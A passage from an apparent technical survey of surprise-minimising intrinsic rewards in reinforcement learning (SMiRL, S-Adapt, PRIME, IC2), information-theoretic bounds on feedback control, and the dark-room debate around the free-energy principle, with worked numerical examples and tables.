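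The haunted house is the clearest test of whether an agent will accept surprise early in exchange for familiarity later. The doors move between episodes, so the agent has to search through unfamiliar places to find one. The trained agent experienced more surprise at the start of an episode than a less patient policy would, and much less afterwards.

Curiosity can help with such a search. SMiRL alone struggled to produce a walking gait on the treadmill, and adding ICM's reward kept the robot on it for longer. The two rewards can work together, though they seem opposed, because ICM rewards errors in predicting the next state from the present one, while SMiRL penalises states that are rare in the record. A new but regular gait can score well on both for a while.

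The competing agents in these comparisons all sought surprise, so the results show that avoiding surprise works better in hazardous environments. They do not show that an agent has to lower state entropy, because no agent was trained to lower prediction error instead. Fireballs and falls are rare and hard to predict, so either penalty could have produced the same behaviour.

When states are discrete, the reward log p_θ(s') is never positive, so an agent could avoid further penalties by ending the episode. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues therefore emptied the board when it filled up and let the episode continue, keeping the record of states already visited.

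The SMiRL reward can also be added to ordinary task rewards. In DefendTheLine, a second Doom scene in which enemies advance and ammunition is limited, agents given the SMiRL reward learned to survive much sooner than agents given either curiosity bonus or no bonus. With the SMiRL reward added, a humanoid learning to walk fell less often and learned faster. It fell even less when its record of states began with eight examples of walking, each 256 time steps long. In Tetris, starting the record with a picture of a checkerboard led the agent to arrange the blocks in that pattern. A record filled in advance acts like a preset preference for the states it contains, although its influence fades as the agent adds the states it visits.

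The effect of the added reward depends on its weight. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, tested the reward in a simulated controller that sets energy prices for office workers. The controller earned it when the workers' hourly energy use stayed much the same from day to day. With a weight of 0.12, the controller learned in about 50,000 steps what took 110,000 without the added reward. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and with weights of 0.25 or more the controller settled on a worse policy than it found without the added reward.

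### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues chose worlds with disturbances because, without them, doing nothing would be enough to keep the state familiar. To tell the two kinds of world apart, they compare the state entropy of three policies: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty (RND) and one that minimises surprise (SMiRL). The relative entropy gap is

(H_novelty − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random)

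In a stable world, random actions achieve little, so a random agent's state entropy is already close to the minimum. Only a novelty seeker moves far from it, so the gap is positive. For example, if the random, novelty-seeking and surprise-minimising policies have entropies of 2, 6 and 1 bits in a maze, the gap is (6 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 3 bits. In an unstable world, the random agent already sees almost as much variety as the novelty seeker. Only a surprise minimiser makes a large difference, so the gap is negative. If the same three policies have entropies of 8, 9 and 2 bits in a storm, the gap is (9 − 8) − (8 − 2) = −5 bits.

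The gap depends on the algorithms used to measure it as well as on the environment. For example, if SMiRL fails to find the hut in the storm, the storm will look more stable than it is.

A positive gap is a sign that the agent may stay put, like the person in the dark room. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built two small worlds to show when penalising entropy helps and when it fails. In Butterflies, the insects move at random, and the agent removes one by catching it. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it should find a goal. A SMiRL agent catches butterflies, because each catch removes a source of variety, but it stands still in the maze. An agent with the opposite reward finds the goal but avoids the butterflies.

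### Letting the agent choose a direction

Hugessen and colleagues respond with S-Adapt, which chooses before each episode whether to reward familiar states or unfamiliar ones. It treats the choice like a gambler's choice between two slot machines, mostly playing the one that has paid better but sometimes trying the other. The payoff is

|H_episode − H_random| / H_random

where H_episode is the entropy of the density at the end of the episode. A random agent can't respond to what it sees, so a large departure from its entropy, in either direction, suggests that the agent has some control.

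Both options have the same denominator. If each policy does its job, S-Adapt therefore ends up minimising surprise when H_random − H_min is larger than H_max − H_random, and maximising it otherwise. This is the condition for a negative relative entropy gap, so S-Adapt in effect measures the gap while it learns and acts on its sign. (The equivalence has no published source.)

The agents trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. S-Adapt reliably found the goal in the maze and learned to survive in Tetris. On a large Butterflies map (32 by 32 cells), it caught more than half the butterflies, but on a 10 by 10 map it chose to maximise surprise and avoided them. Its behaviour also depended on the number of butterflies. When the large map was very crowded, a random agent caught many by chance, so avoiding them made a bigger difference than catching them, and S-Adapt avoided them. When butterflies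 were very scarce, it caught nearly all of them, and in between it kept switching.

The same agent will lower state entropy in one world and raise it in another that differs only in how crowded it is, so a designer who wants the butterflies caught, or left alone, would find it hard to use. Hugessen and colleagues tested S-Adapt on simplified Atari games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, it matched an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, though, an agent trained on the score had about the same state entropy as a random one, so lowering or raising entropy gave little guidance.

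Fickinger and colleagues make the two aims compete instead. An "Explore" policy and a "Control" policy take turns moving the same body. Control tries to reach familiar observations, and Explore is rewarded according to how surprising Control's observations then are. In one example, Control learns to lock a door so that Explore can't take the body into a room full of randomly moving objects. They found it helpful to count only the surprise in the second half of Control's turn, which gives Control time to take surprising actions that reduce surprise later.

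### Rewarding surprise that the agent can learn from

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing the problem the agent is trying to solve. Their method, PRIME, uses a single objective:

information gain − λ × noise

Noise is again the part of the expected surprise that learning cannot remove, and information gain is the rest.

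Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. The first flip has an expected surprise of 1 bit, all of it information gain, so the agent's score rises by 1. Later flips don't change the score. Each flip of a coin that the agent knows is fair also has an expected surprise of 1 bit, but all of it is noise. With λ at 0.5, the value in their experiments, each of these flips lowers the score by 0.5.

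An agent with this objective should explore the maze while it still has something to learn there, and prefer quieter actions once it has learned all it can. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on versions of Butterflies and Maze with 10 by 10 cells, 100-step episodes and six butterflies, using 15 seeds. The Maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over seeds:

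| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

(Disagreement is a curiosity method that rewards the agent for reaching states where several models make different predictions.)

PRIME did well in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, a plain novelty-seeking method. RND was slightly worse than PRIME at catching butterflies and better in the maze. SMiRL made 2.71 catches, not many more than the 2.45 made by a policy that walks to the centre and waits. PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 0.04 by the end of training, as expected from its objective, because a maze it has learned offers no more information and contains no noise to avoid. The study did not compare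 PRIME with S-Adapt.

The results also do not show an agent avoiding noise. In practice, PRIME replaces information gain with a bonus for rarely tried combinations of position, action and number of butterflies left. Catching a butterfly changes that number, which creates new combinations. Furutanpey and Dustdar report that this novelty was the main reason the agent kept hunting, and that testing whether the agent avoids noise would require a world where the noise persists.

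Even if it worked perfectly, PRIME would give an agent different incentives from SMiRL. It penalises noise in the next state, much as PARL does, but has no term for the variety of states the agent visits. An agent that understands the timer lamp therefore has no reason to replace it with a clip.

### Resisting predictable change

SMiRL does give the agent that reason, including in the case of the punctual train from the discussion of prediction error. If the train stands at a platform for half of every hour, an agent that can see the platform loses about 1 bit a step however well it knows the timetable, so it has a reason to block the line.

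Rhinehart and colleagues similarly distinguish two agents in a changing outdoor scene. The first reduces its uncertainty about the scene at each moment, so it gathers information and makes the scene predictable, but it has no reason to prevent changes it can foresee. The second reduces the entropy of the states it visits, so it also tries to stop the scene from changing. Rhinehart and colleagues prefer the second objective because they suspect that an agent skilled at preventing change will learn more complex behaviour.

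Of the three penalties, only the state-entropy penalty discourages predictable change in itself. Such change adds nothing to the prediction-error penalty if the agent has a good model, and it can add to the information penalty only if the agent's actions depend on it.

This resistance depends on the within-episode reading and on the kind of density. Suppose the state also includes a clock that the agent can't stop, which shows one of 24 equally common times, and the timetable fixes whether the train is there at each time. The clock and the train together then have an entropy of 4.58 bits, the same as the clock alone. With a density that captures this link, the agent gains nothing by stopping the train. SMiRL's usual densities treat the clock and the train as independent, so the penalty is 5.58 bits with the service running and 4.58 without it, and the agent still has a reason to block the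 line. (This example has no published source.) Likewise, the per-step reading does not penalise the timer lamp, because it compares states only at the same time step. SMiRL gives the policy the step count but leaves it out of the density.

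## How much information it takes to keep a noisy world in order

Keeping state entropy low conflicts with reading few bits when an agent has to look for disturbances to undo them, as it did when it toggled the knocked lamp back. Control theorists and physicists have worked out the minimum information such control needs. Their results also show how an agent can sometimes achieve order without reading anything.

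### One bit read removes at most one bit of entropy

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that act in open loop, without looking at the system, with feedback controllers, which look first. If X is the state before the action and C is the controller's choice of action, then

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable in open loop + I(X; C)

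So each bit a controller reads lets it remove at most one bit more than it could have removed blind.

If a lamp is on half the time and its only control is a toggle, toggling it without looking still leaves it on half the time, so open-loop control removes no entropy. An agent that looks first gains 1 bit of information, toggles the lamp only if it is on, and removes all of the lamp's 1 bit of entropy.

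Touchette and Lloyd give a simple proof in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Once a controller has observed the state and chosen an action, it is like an open-loop controller with a narrower range of possible states. Its initial uncertainty is on average H(X | C) instead of H(X), which is lower by I(X; C). Its action then removes at most the open-loop maximum. An onlooker who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result, so the total reduction cannot exceed I(X; C) plus the open-loop maximum. That maximum must be taken over all starting distributions, because observing the state changes the distribution from which the controller starts.

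An agent can also waste the information it reads. Suppose the lamp is off nine times in ten, and the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the agent toggles the lamp whenever the sensor shows "on", it turns the lamp off exactly as often as it turns it on. The agent reads 0.211 bits, but the lamp's entropy stays at 0.469 bits.

The result depends heavily on the available actions. A button that turns the lamp off from either state removes the full bit of entropy without anyone observing the lamp. Touchette and Lloyd point out that using the toggle requires information only because it never maps two states to one. They give a hand brake as an everyday example of open-loop control.

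Their inequality covers a single action. When a controller acts repeatedly on a system that has not yet settled, only information that the earlier actions did not already carry lowers the entropy further (Cao and Feito, 2012, *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*). The sequence count penalises the same quantity, so it is the natural measure for an agent that has to keep a system in order.

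### The data-rate theorem

Noise is one reason why an agent has to keep reading. Another is instability, because a broom balanced on a hand falls even in still air. The data-rate theorem gives the information rate that a controller needs to stop such a system from running away. For a linear system it is

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the directions with |λᵢ| > 1

where λᵢ is the factor by which a deviation in direction i grows at each step. If the broom's lean doubles every step in one direction and grows by half in the other, the controller needs more than 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits a step. Directions in which deviations shrink add nothing. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) lists versions of the theorem for noiseless and noisy systems.

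This is the minimum information needed just to keep the system stable. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), this minimum does not depend on the noise, but the information needed for a given accuracy does. The minimum is zero for a system that settles by itself, however noisy it is. The formula does not apply directly to every nonlinear system, so *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses it only as motivation in a study of a simulated walker.

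### The price of a steady state

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, cover noise and instability together. They consider a controller that holds a system's state in a steady distribution, and ask how fast the entropy would rise at the instant the controller stopped. They call this the passive entropy rate, and prove that

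information rate ≥ passive entropy rate

The information rate is the sequence count per unit of time, except that it treats the change the controller makes to the state as the action. This change can differ from the button the policy presses.

The proof follows the entropy through one short interval:

1. The controller shifts the state, and then the passive dynamics act on it. In a steady state the entropy ends where it began, so the controller must remove exactly as much as the passive dynamics add.
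2. Imagine an onlooker who knows the record of past shifts. Learning the latest shift narrows down where the state was, by an amount equal to the new information in that shift. The shift then moves all the remaining possibilities together, which does not narrow them further.
3. The entropy removed therefore equals the new information, minus any increase in what the record reveals about the state.
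4. The passive dynamics can only weaken the link between the record and the state. In a steady state that link has to be as strong at the end of the interval as at the start, so the shift cannot have weakened it. The increase in step 3 is thus zero or positive, and the controller removes no more entropy than it reads.

Their simplest example is a bit that flips at random at rate γ, while a controller tries to keep it in the right state. Let ρ be the share of time it spends there. When control stops, ρ starts to fall at rate (2ρ − 1)γ, and the entropy rises by log₂[ρ/(1 − ρ)] for each unit of fall. Multiplying the two gives

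information rate ≥ (2ρ − 1) γ log₂[ρ/(1 − ρ)]

(The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are in nats.) For a flip rate of 1:

| Time in the right state | State entropy, bits | Information needed, bits per unit time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.54 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 6.50 |

The last improvements take the most information. Going from 90% to 99% lowers the state entropy by 0.39 bits and takes almost 4 more bits per unit of time. Perfect order would take an unlimited information rate, because the controller would have to catch every flip the instant it happened.

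The formula also shows when an agent that pays both penalties should bother to control the bit. Write m = 2ρ − 1. In nats,

entropy removed = m²/2 + m⁴/12 + m⁶/30 + …

information rate = γ(2m² + 2m⁴/3 + 2m⁶/5 + …)

Each term in the second line is at least 4γ times the matching term in the first. With a flip rate of 1, an agent should therefore leave the bit alone unless the penalty per unit of time on a bit of state entropy is more than four times the penalty on a bit read. This threshold has no published source. The exchange rate is worse than Touchette and Lloyd's one-for-one rate because the noise keeps restoring the entropy, and the controller has to remove it again.

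### Why the cheapest controller makes mistakes

Leighton and colleagues find that the controller that uses the least information occasionally toggles the bit even when it is correct. To keep the bit correct 70% of the time, it toggles a wrong bit at a rate of 2.33 and a correct one at a rate of 0.43. It acts once per unit of time on average, and three in ten of its actions make a correct bit wrong.

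An error-free controller reaches the same 70% with only 0.4 actions per unit of time, but it reads about 0.67 bits per unit of time instead of 0.49, according to the paper's formula worked out for this case. Each of its actions shows that the bit was wrong just before and is right just after. Noise soon makes this information out of date, so some of what the controller read did not lower the entropy. The record of actions by the controller that reads the least information shows nothing about the bit's present state, so no such information is lost to noise.

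Leighton and colleagues describe the strategy that uses the least information as running the passive dynamics backwards in time, with the right probabilities. They prove that it meets the bound whenever the noise is the same in every state, and conjecture that it comes close more generally. This strategy minimises only information, so if each toggle also took effort, the error-free controller might be the better choice, since it acts less than half as often.

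### Quieter surroundings need fewer bits

The information needed is proportional to the flip rate, so halving the flip rate halves it. Keeping the world in the right state 90% of the time then takes 1.27 bits per unit of time instead of 2.54. If the agent kept reading 2.54 bits, it could cut the time in the wrong state from 10% to about 2.4%.

The formula suggests that an agent that needs order and is penalised for each bit it uses gains by changing the passive dynamics, because watching uses bits for as long as the order has to last. This is an inference, not a published result. Suppose a shield halves the flip rate, and the agent must read 20 extra bits to fit it. At 90% order, the shield saves those 20 bits after 16 units of time. A clip that stops the flips altogether would do so after 8, if it took the same number of bits to fit. Moving to a quieter place also reduces the number of bits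 the agent needs to maintain order.

Slower flips still reduce the total penalty when the agent can choose how reliably to keep the bit right. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit of reward per unit of time for each bit of state entropy, and 0.1 for each bit read. With a flip rate of 1, the best controller keeps the bit right about 96% of the time, for a total penalty of 0.66 per unit of time. With a flip rate of 0.5, it keeps the bit right about 99% of the time, for a total of 0.40, and with a clip the penalty is zero.

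Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application*, derive a similar limit for a quantity that drifts back towards its average while noise pushes it around:

information rate ≥ σ²/(2V) − μ

in nats, where σ² is the strength of the noise, V is the variance the controller has to maintain, and μ is the rate at which the quantity returns by itself. If σ² is 2, V is 0.1 and μ is 1, the controller needs 9 nats per unit of time. Halving the noise lowers this to 4 nats. A stronger spring could save as much, but μ would have to rise from 1 to 6. At 10, the spring alone would be enough.

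The application is a cell that keeps the number of copies of a molecule steady. For one standard kind of noisy channel, the lowest achievable ratio of variance to mean in that number is 1/(ℓC + 1), where ℓ is the molecule's average lifetime and C is the channel's capacity. If the molecule lasts twice as long, the cell needs half the capacity to keep the number equally steady.

A naturally stable place is less useful when the agent needs high accuracy. Leighton and colleagues study a particle on a surface shaped like a sombrero, with an unstable peak in the middle and a circular valley around it. Under their approximation for tight control, holding the particle within a mean squared distance of 0.1 takes about 61 bits per unit of time on the peak and 55 in the valley. Nearly all of that information is needed to counteract noise. Moving from the peak to the valley reduces the rate by about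 a tenth, while halving the noise on the peak would reduce it by almost half.

Bodies can replace information in the same way. Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020), in *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, simulated an arm that points at a target and a pair of walking legs, once with springy muscles and once with motors that apply torque directly. They made the control signals coarser until the movement failed, and counted the bits that remained:

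| Movement | Muscles, motor signals | Muscles, sensor signals | Torque motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing, bits per second | 67.5 | 222.5 | 310.3 |
| Walking, bits per second | 1,490 | 1,290 | 3,280 |

In an earlier study of hopping, muscles reduced the information needed almost twentyfold. The counts depend on the controller as well as the body, since another setting of the walking motors needed 6,460 bits per second. They also measure the resolution of signals rather than mutual information. The experiment shows that a better body can reduce the number of bits needed, but because the researchers chose the muscles, it doesn't show that an agent penalised for using bits would try to build such a body.

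### Order without looking

An agent with the right button may not need to change the passive dynamics. Suppose the bit is a lamp that should be off but flips at random at rate γ, and the agent presses an "off" button at random times, at rate r, without looking at the lamp. The lamp is then off for a share (γ + r)/(2γ + r) of the time. If γ is 1, eight presses per unit of time keep it off 90% of the time, and 98 presses keep it off 99% of the time. Because the policy reads no bits, low state entropy no longer conflicts with reading few bits. The agent has to press often instead, and when the lamp is off 90% of the time, nine presses in ten do nothing because it is already off.

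This does not break the bound, because Leighton and colleagues count the information in the change to the lamp. A press turns the lamp off if it is on and does nothing if it is already off, so the change depends on the lamp's state even though the decision to press does not. At 70% order, the blind agent presses 1.33 times per unit of time and changes the lamp exactly as the error-free toggler does, so the 2026 measure assigns both 0.67 bits. A penalty on the information the policy uses would apply only to the toggler.

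The supplement to the paper separates the two contributions:

passive entropy rate ≤ information gained by the controller + information in the push that the controller does not hold

For the blind button, the controller's share is zero and the button's mechanism supplies all the information. If a push depends only on the controller's internal state, the last term is zero and the controller has to gather all the information itself.

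The information bound also depends on where one draws the line between controller and system. In the units of Leighton and colleagues, a spring holds a jittering particle at a variance of 1. The bound is zero if the spring counts as part of the passive dynamics and 1 nat (1.44 bits) per unit of time if it counts as part of the controller, although the particle moves the same way in both cases and no policy observes anything. A clip on the lamp can likewise be treated as part of the passive dynamics once it is in place.

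The bound therefore limits a policy when the policy has to supply all the dependence on the state, as it does with a toggle or a motor that applies a chosen force. It does not limit a policy whose actuator responds to the state by itself, as an "off" button or a spring does. To know whether a bits penalty will stop an agent from imposing order, a designer has to check which actuators the agent can reach. An agent with only a toggle incurs a large penalty for imposing order, but an agent with a reset button may only have to press it.

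For a policy without memory, the same bound applies to the per-observation count, which is always at least as large as the other count. The bound gives the minimum information needed to keep order, but it doesn't give a reason to want order.

The bound also does not cover the period before the steady state. Leighton and colleagues leave to future work the question of what it takes to move a system from one state to another, including any information an agent has to read while it fits the clip.

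## When part of the world is out of sight

An agent that sees only part of the world, such as a robot with a camera, can make its surroundings look orderly by looking elsewhere, without changing them. Its observations depend on a hidden state, and it can use them to form a belief, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. A penalty can apply to observations, beliefs or hidden states, and the choice can reverse the agent's incentives.

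Suppose the knocked lamp stands behind a curtain that the agent can open or close. The lamp still changes one time in ten, and the agent does nothing about it. In bits per step:

| Penalty | Curtain open | Curtain closed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, next observation | 0.469 | 0 |
| Prediction error, next hidden state | 0.469 | 1 |
| Entropy of observations | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy of hidden states | 1 | 1 |

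Closing the curtain lets the agent avoid seeing the lamp but does not stabilise it. It removes both penalties on observations, more than doubles the prediction error for the lamp itself, and leaves the lamp's state entropy unchanged.

A bits penalty is zero in both cases, because the agent's actions don't depend on the lamp. This penalty usually applies to observations, which are the policy's only source of information. It can therefore count bits that aren't about the world. For example, an agent whose actions follow the static in a broken sensor uses bits from its observations but learns nothing about the hidden state.

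For state entropy, the definition of mutual information gives the size of the gap. If S is the hidden state and X the observation, then

H(S) − H(X) = H(S | X) − H(X | S)

The first term on the right is what the observation leaves open about the state, and the second is the noise in the sensor. Behind the closed curtain they are 1 and 0. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study agents that try to visit as many states as possible, and prove that H(S) is at least H(X) − H(X | S). Varied observations from a reliable sensor therefore guarantee varied states. An agent that minimises entropy needs a guarantee in the other direction, that dull observations mean a quiet world. Zamboni and colleagues do print an upper limit on the gap, the log of the largest singular value of the matrix that gives the odds of each observation in each state. But the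 closed curtain breaks it. With two states and one observation, the largest singular value is √2, so the limit is half a bit, while the gap is a whole bit. (This counterexample has no published source.)

### The dark-room argument

The closed curtain is a small version of an old objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things perceive and act so as to keep surprise low. The objection runs as follows:

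1. An agent acts only to keep the average surprise of its observations low.
2. The surprise of an observation depends only on how often the agent has that observation.
3. In a dark, silent room the observation is always the same, so its surprise falls to zero.
4. The agent can reach such a room and stay there.
5. It should therefore go to the nearest dark room and never leave.

Thornton makes this case in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a written conversation with Friston and the philosopher Clark. Animals do not behave this way, so at least one premise must be false of them. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, defenders of the theory typically deny that stimulation is surprising in itself. But a designer can make the first two premises true of an artificial agent by writing them into the reward. The conclusion is then a prediction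 about what the agent will learn to do.

Hunger would not drive an agent out of a dark room if the penalty is on prediction error. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that hunger there is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the agent dies. A penalty on state entropy could still give the agent a reason to leave. If hunger rises through eight levels and spends equal time at each, a good model predicts it almost perfectly, but the distribution of hunger levels has 3 bits of entropy. An agent that senses its hunger could lower that entropy by eating regularly, and would leave the room if searching for food added less entropy than the meals removed.

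### Surprise relative to fixed preferences

Friston replies that the second premise uses the wrong quantity. His theory concerns H(s | m), the average surprise under a model m that the creature brings with it, rather than the entropy of the observations, H(s), which is lowest in a dark room. H(s | m) is written like a conditional entropy but works like the cross-entropy of a forecaster who believes m. The model includes the creature's body and its inherited expectations, so a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that evolved to live in one, such as the cave-dwelling animals Friston mentions.

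Some invented numbers show how this changes the ranking. Suppose a creature's fixed preferences give darkness a probability of 1% and divide the other 99% equally among 16 daylight scenes. A moment of darkness then has a surprise of 6.64 bits, and a moment in any daylight scene has 4.01 bits. If surprise were instead measured against the creature's own record of visits, a long stay in the dark would have a surprise near zero, and a tour of all 16 scenes would have 4 bits.

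These preferences get the creature out of the dark but don't make it explore. It could stare at one daylight scene forever, at the same 4.01 bits per moment as touring them all. The formula that Schwartenbeck and colleagues use also rewards the entropy of the outcomes, so touring the scenes scores −0.01, staring at one scores −4.01 and sitting in darkness scores −6.64.

A second reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences* (2020), is that leaving the room raises prediction error for a while but teaches the agent things that lower it later. An agent that minimises surprise over a long period should therefore seek information. It no longer has this reason to do so once it has nothing useful left to learn, and the argument leaves unspecified how far ahead the agent looks.

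### Do goals come back in?

In the conversation, Thornton objects that a principle of low surprise fits any behaviour until someone says where the probabilities come from. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, each with a pink blob in its picture. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third, which understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All of them are reducing surprise. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, selects among such models, and that the one with the lowest average surprise survives.

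Sun and Firestone press the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that the explanation that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there is either false, since people may make no such prediction, or trivial, since any behaviour could be explained the same way. One could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

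In their reply, *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept that their theory draws no essential line between goals and predictions. An organism holds some predictions, such as adequate blood sugar, with so much confidence that it changes the world to fit them. It revises others when the evidence goes against them. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths, for example, may find out otherwise and lower the expectation. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the theory becomes testable once someone has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations.

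Sun and Firestone reply in a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that we can tell which predictions are optimistic only by appealing to desires. An ascetic, for example, might hopefully predict a day of solitary meditation rather than a feast. They also point out that people sometimes try to defeat their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash, but a mechanism that makes predictions come true should lead them to drink more.

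The dispute about human minds remains open, but for a designed agent the algebra is short. Take any reward r(o) that depends on the observation o, and define a preference p*(o) proportional to exp r(o). With natural logarithms,

−log p*(o) = constant − r(o)

so minimising surprise relative to p* is the same as maximising the reward. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) likewise notes that ordinary reinforcement learning results when the target contains only a reward. A designer who gets an agent out of the dark room with fixed preferences has therefore given it a task. This may be a good idea, but it doesn't make a penalty on the variety of observations any safer to use by itself.

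### Penalising beliefs instead of observations

Rhinehart and colleagues take another approach with Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2). The method uses no task reward or fixed preferences, and applies the idea of low surprise to the agent's beliefs about what it can't see.

They illustrate this with an agent in a field with trees, changeable weather and a goat. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view. An agent rewarded only for predictable observations could leave the goat there. If the agent also keeps track of where the goat might be, its belief spreads over more and more of the field. To keep the average entropy of its beliefs low, it has to find the goat and build a fence around it. Later it builds a house, where the weather hardly changes inside.

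Rhinehart and colleagues also explain why an earlier argument of Friston's does not apply to the goat example. Friston argued that the entropy of observations limits the entropy of hidden states, but his proof assumes a smooth, reversible mapping between the two, which does not exist when part of the world is out of view.

IC2 learns its beliefs from camera images. An encoder network combines the images and actions so far into a belief q_t over a latent state z_t, the model's own summary of the world. A second network predicts the next latent state from the present one and the action, and a third reconstructs the image. The agent also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues compare four rewards:

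- Certainty: −H(q_t). The agent gains by knowing the current state.
- Niche creation: the average of log q̄(z) over states z drawn from q_t. This is SMiRL's reward for familiar states, applied to beliefs.
- Information gain: D(q_t‖p), where p is the prediction the model made before the latest image arrived. The agent gains when an image corrects or sharpens its prediction.
- IC2: −D(q_t‖q̄). The agent gains when its present belief resembles its average belief.

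The rewards fit together through another standard identity. If q̄ is the average over the whole episode, then

H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of D(q_t‖q̄)

The first term on the right is how uncertain the agent is, and the second is how much its belief changes. The certainty reward penalises the first, IC2 penalises the second, and niche creation penalises roughly their sum. For a lamp behind the curtain, with exact beliefs and a long episode, the figures in bits per step are:

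| Lamp | Uncertainty | Change in belief | Sum | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocked, curtain closed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knocked, curtain open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
| On a timer that the agent knows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped in a known state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column predicts from the agent's whole previous belief. The published formula predicts from one state drawn from that belief, which would credit the agent with 0.74 bits a step for a lamp it never sees.)

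The certainty reward gives the agent a reason to open the curtain, but no further reason to fit the clip as long as it can keep watching. Information gain is highest when the agent watches and the knocks continue. Niche creation rewards fitting the clip more than any other option.

IC2's penalty is zero for the clipped lamp, but it is also zero for the lamp behind the closed curtain. Its formula equals the niche-creation reward plus H(q_t), and the added term cancels the penalty for being uncertain. An agent in a dark room whose uncertainty has stopped growing therefore already earns the highest IC2 reward possible. Rhinehart and colleagues include the term to encourage exploration, so that the agent might find a broader niche. With exact beliefs, however, the reward by itself gives the agent no reason to go and look. (This consequence has no published source.)

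Beliefs can also mislead the agent. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a "hallucination" problem in agents that maximise the entropy of the states they believe they visit. Such an agent can raise its score by becoming more uncertain, so the paper adds a penalty on uncertainty. An agent that minimises entropy can instead become falsely certain. If its model has no goat in it, the agent is never uncertain about where the goat is and never builds the fence. IC2 therefore trains a separate exploration policy that goes where seven versions of the model make different predictions. The images it collects improve the model, but the main policy doesn't learn from them directly.

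### What the agents did

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three simulated worlds:

| World | What moves | How the agent can stop it | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Particles in one of two rooms | Tag a particle, which freezes it | 100 |
| DefendTheCenter, a Doom scene | Monsters closing in on the agent | Shoot them | 500 |
| OneRoomCapture3D | A bouncing box | Freeze it, or trap it against a wall | 150 |

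TwoRoom directly tests the dark-room argument because one of its two rooms is empty. The larger version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. The agent can't watch every particle at once, but a tagged particle stays where it is, so the agent still knows its position after looking away.

The researchers evaluated each method after 5 million environment steps, using three random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed. They compared the four rewards, and the sum of niche creation and information gain, with SMiRL applied to the camera images and with a method that rewards empowerment, the agent's influence over its future observations. They also tested random agents and "oracle" agents with access to hidden information to show the range of possible performance.

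The SMiRL agent tended to hide. In TwoRoom, it often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. The information-gain agent found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In the Doom scene, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in the middle of its view, where its erratic movements steadily provided information. The empowerment agent showed no controlling behaviour either.

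The IC2 agent found the particles and the box and stopped them, and in the Doom scene it kept turning in one direction and shooting monsters. IC2 and the combined reward gave the most control over the three worlds. In the box world, the agent with the combined reward usually trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this movement gave the agent extra information gain.

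These results support the claim that an agent penalised for varied observations will hide if it can. They are weaker evidence that the IC2 formula is what makes an agent come out of hiding, because the SMiRL and IC2 agents differ both in their reward and in whether they have a learned memory of things out of view. The niche-creation agent is a closer comparison to the IC2 agent, since it applies SMiRL's formula to beliefs. In the Doom scene, it shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth over the stretch it had cleared, so it controlled part of its surroundings and avoided looking at the rest.

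An IC2 agent with exact beliefs could stay in the dark without penalty, so IC2's success probably depends on how the method approximates beliefs or trains the policy. One possible reason is that the model builds each belief from only five samples, so its belief about an unseen particle may jump from step to step even when the true uncertainty is constant. IC2 penalises these jumps. The experiments did not test this explanation.

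### Information gain with the sign reversed

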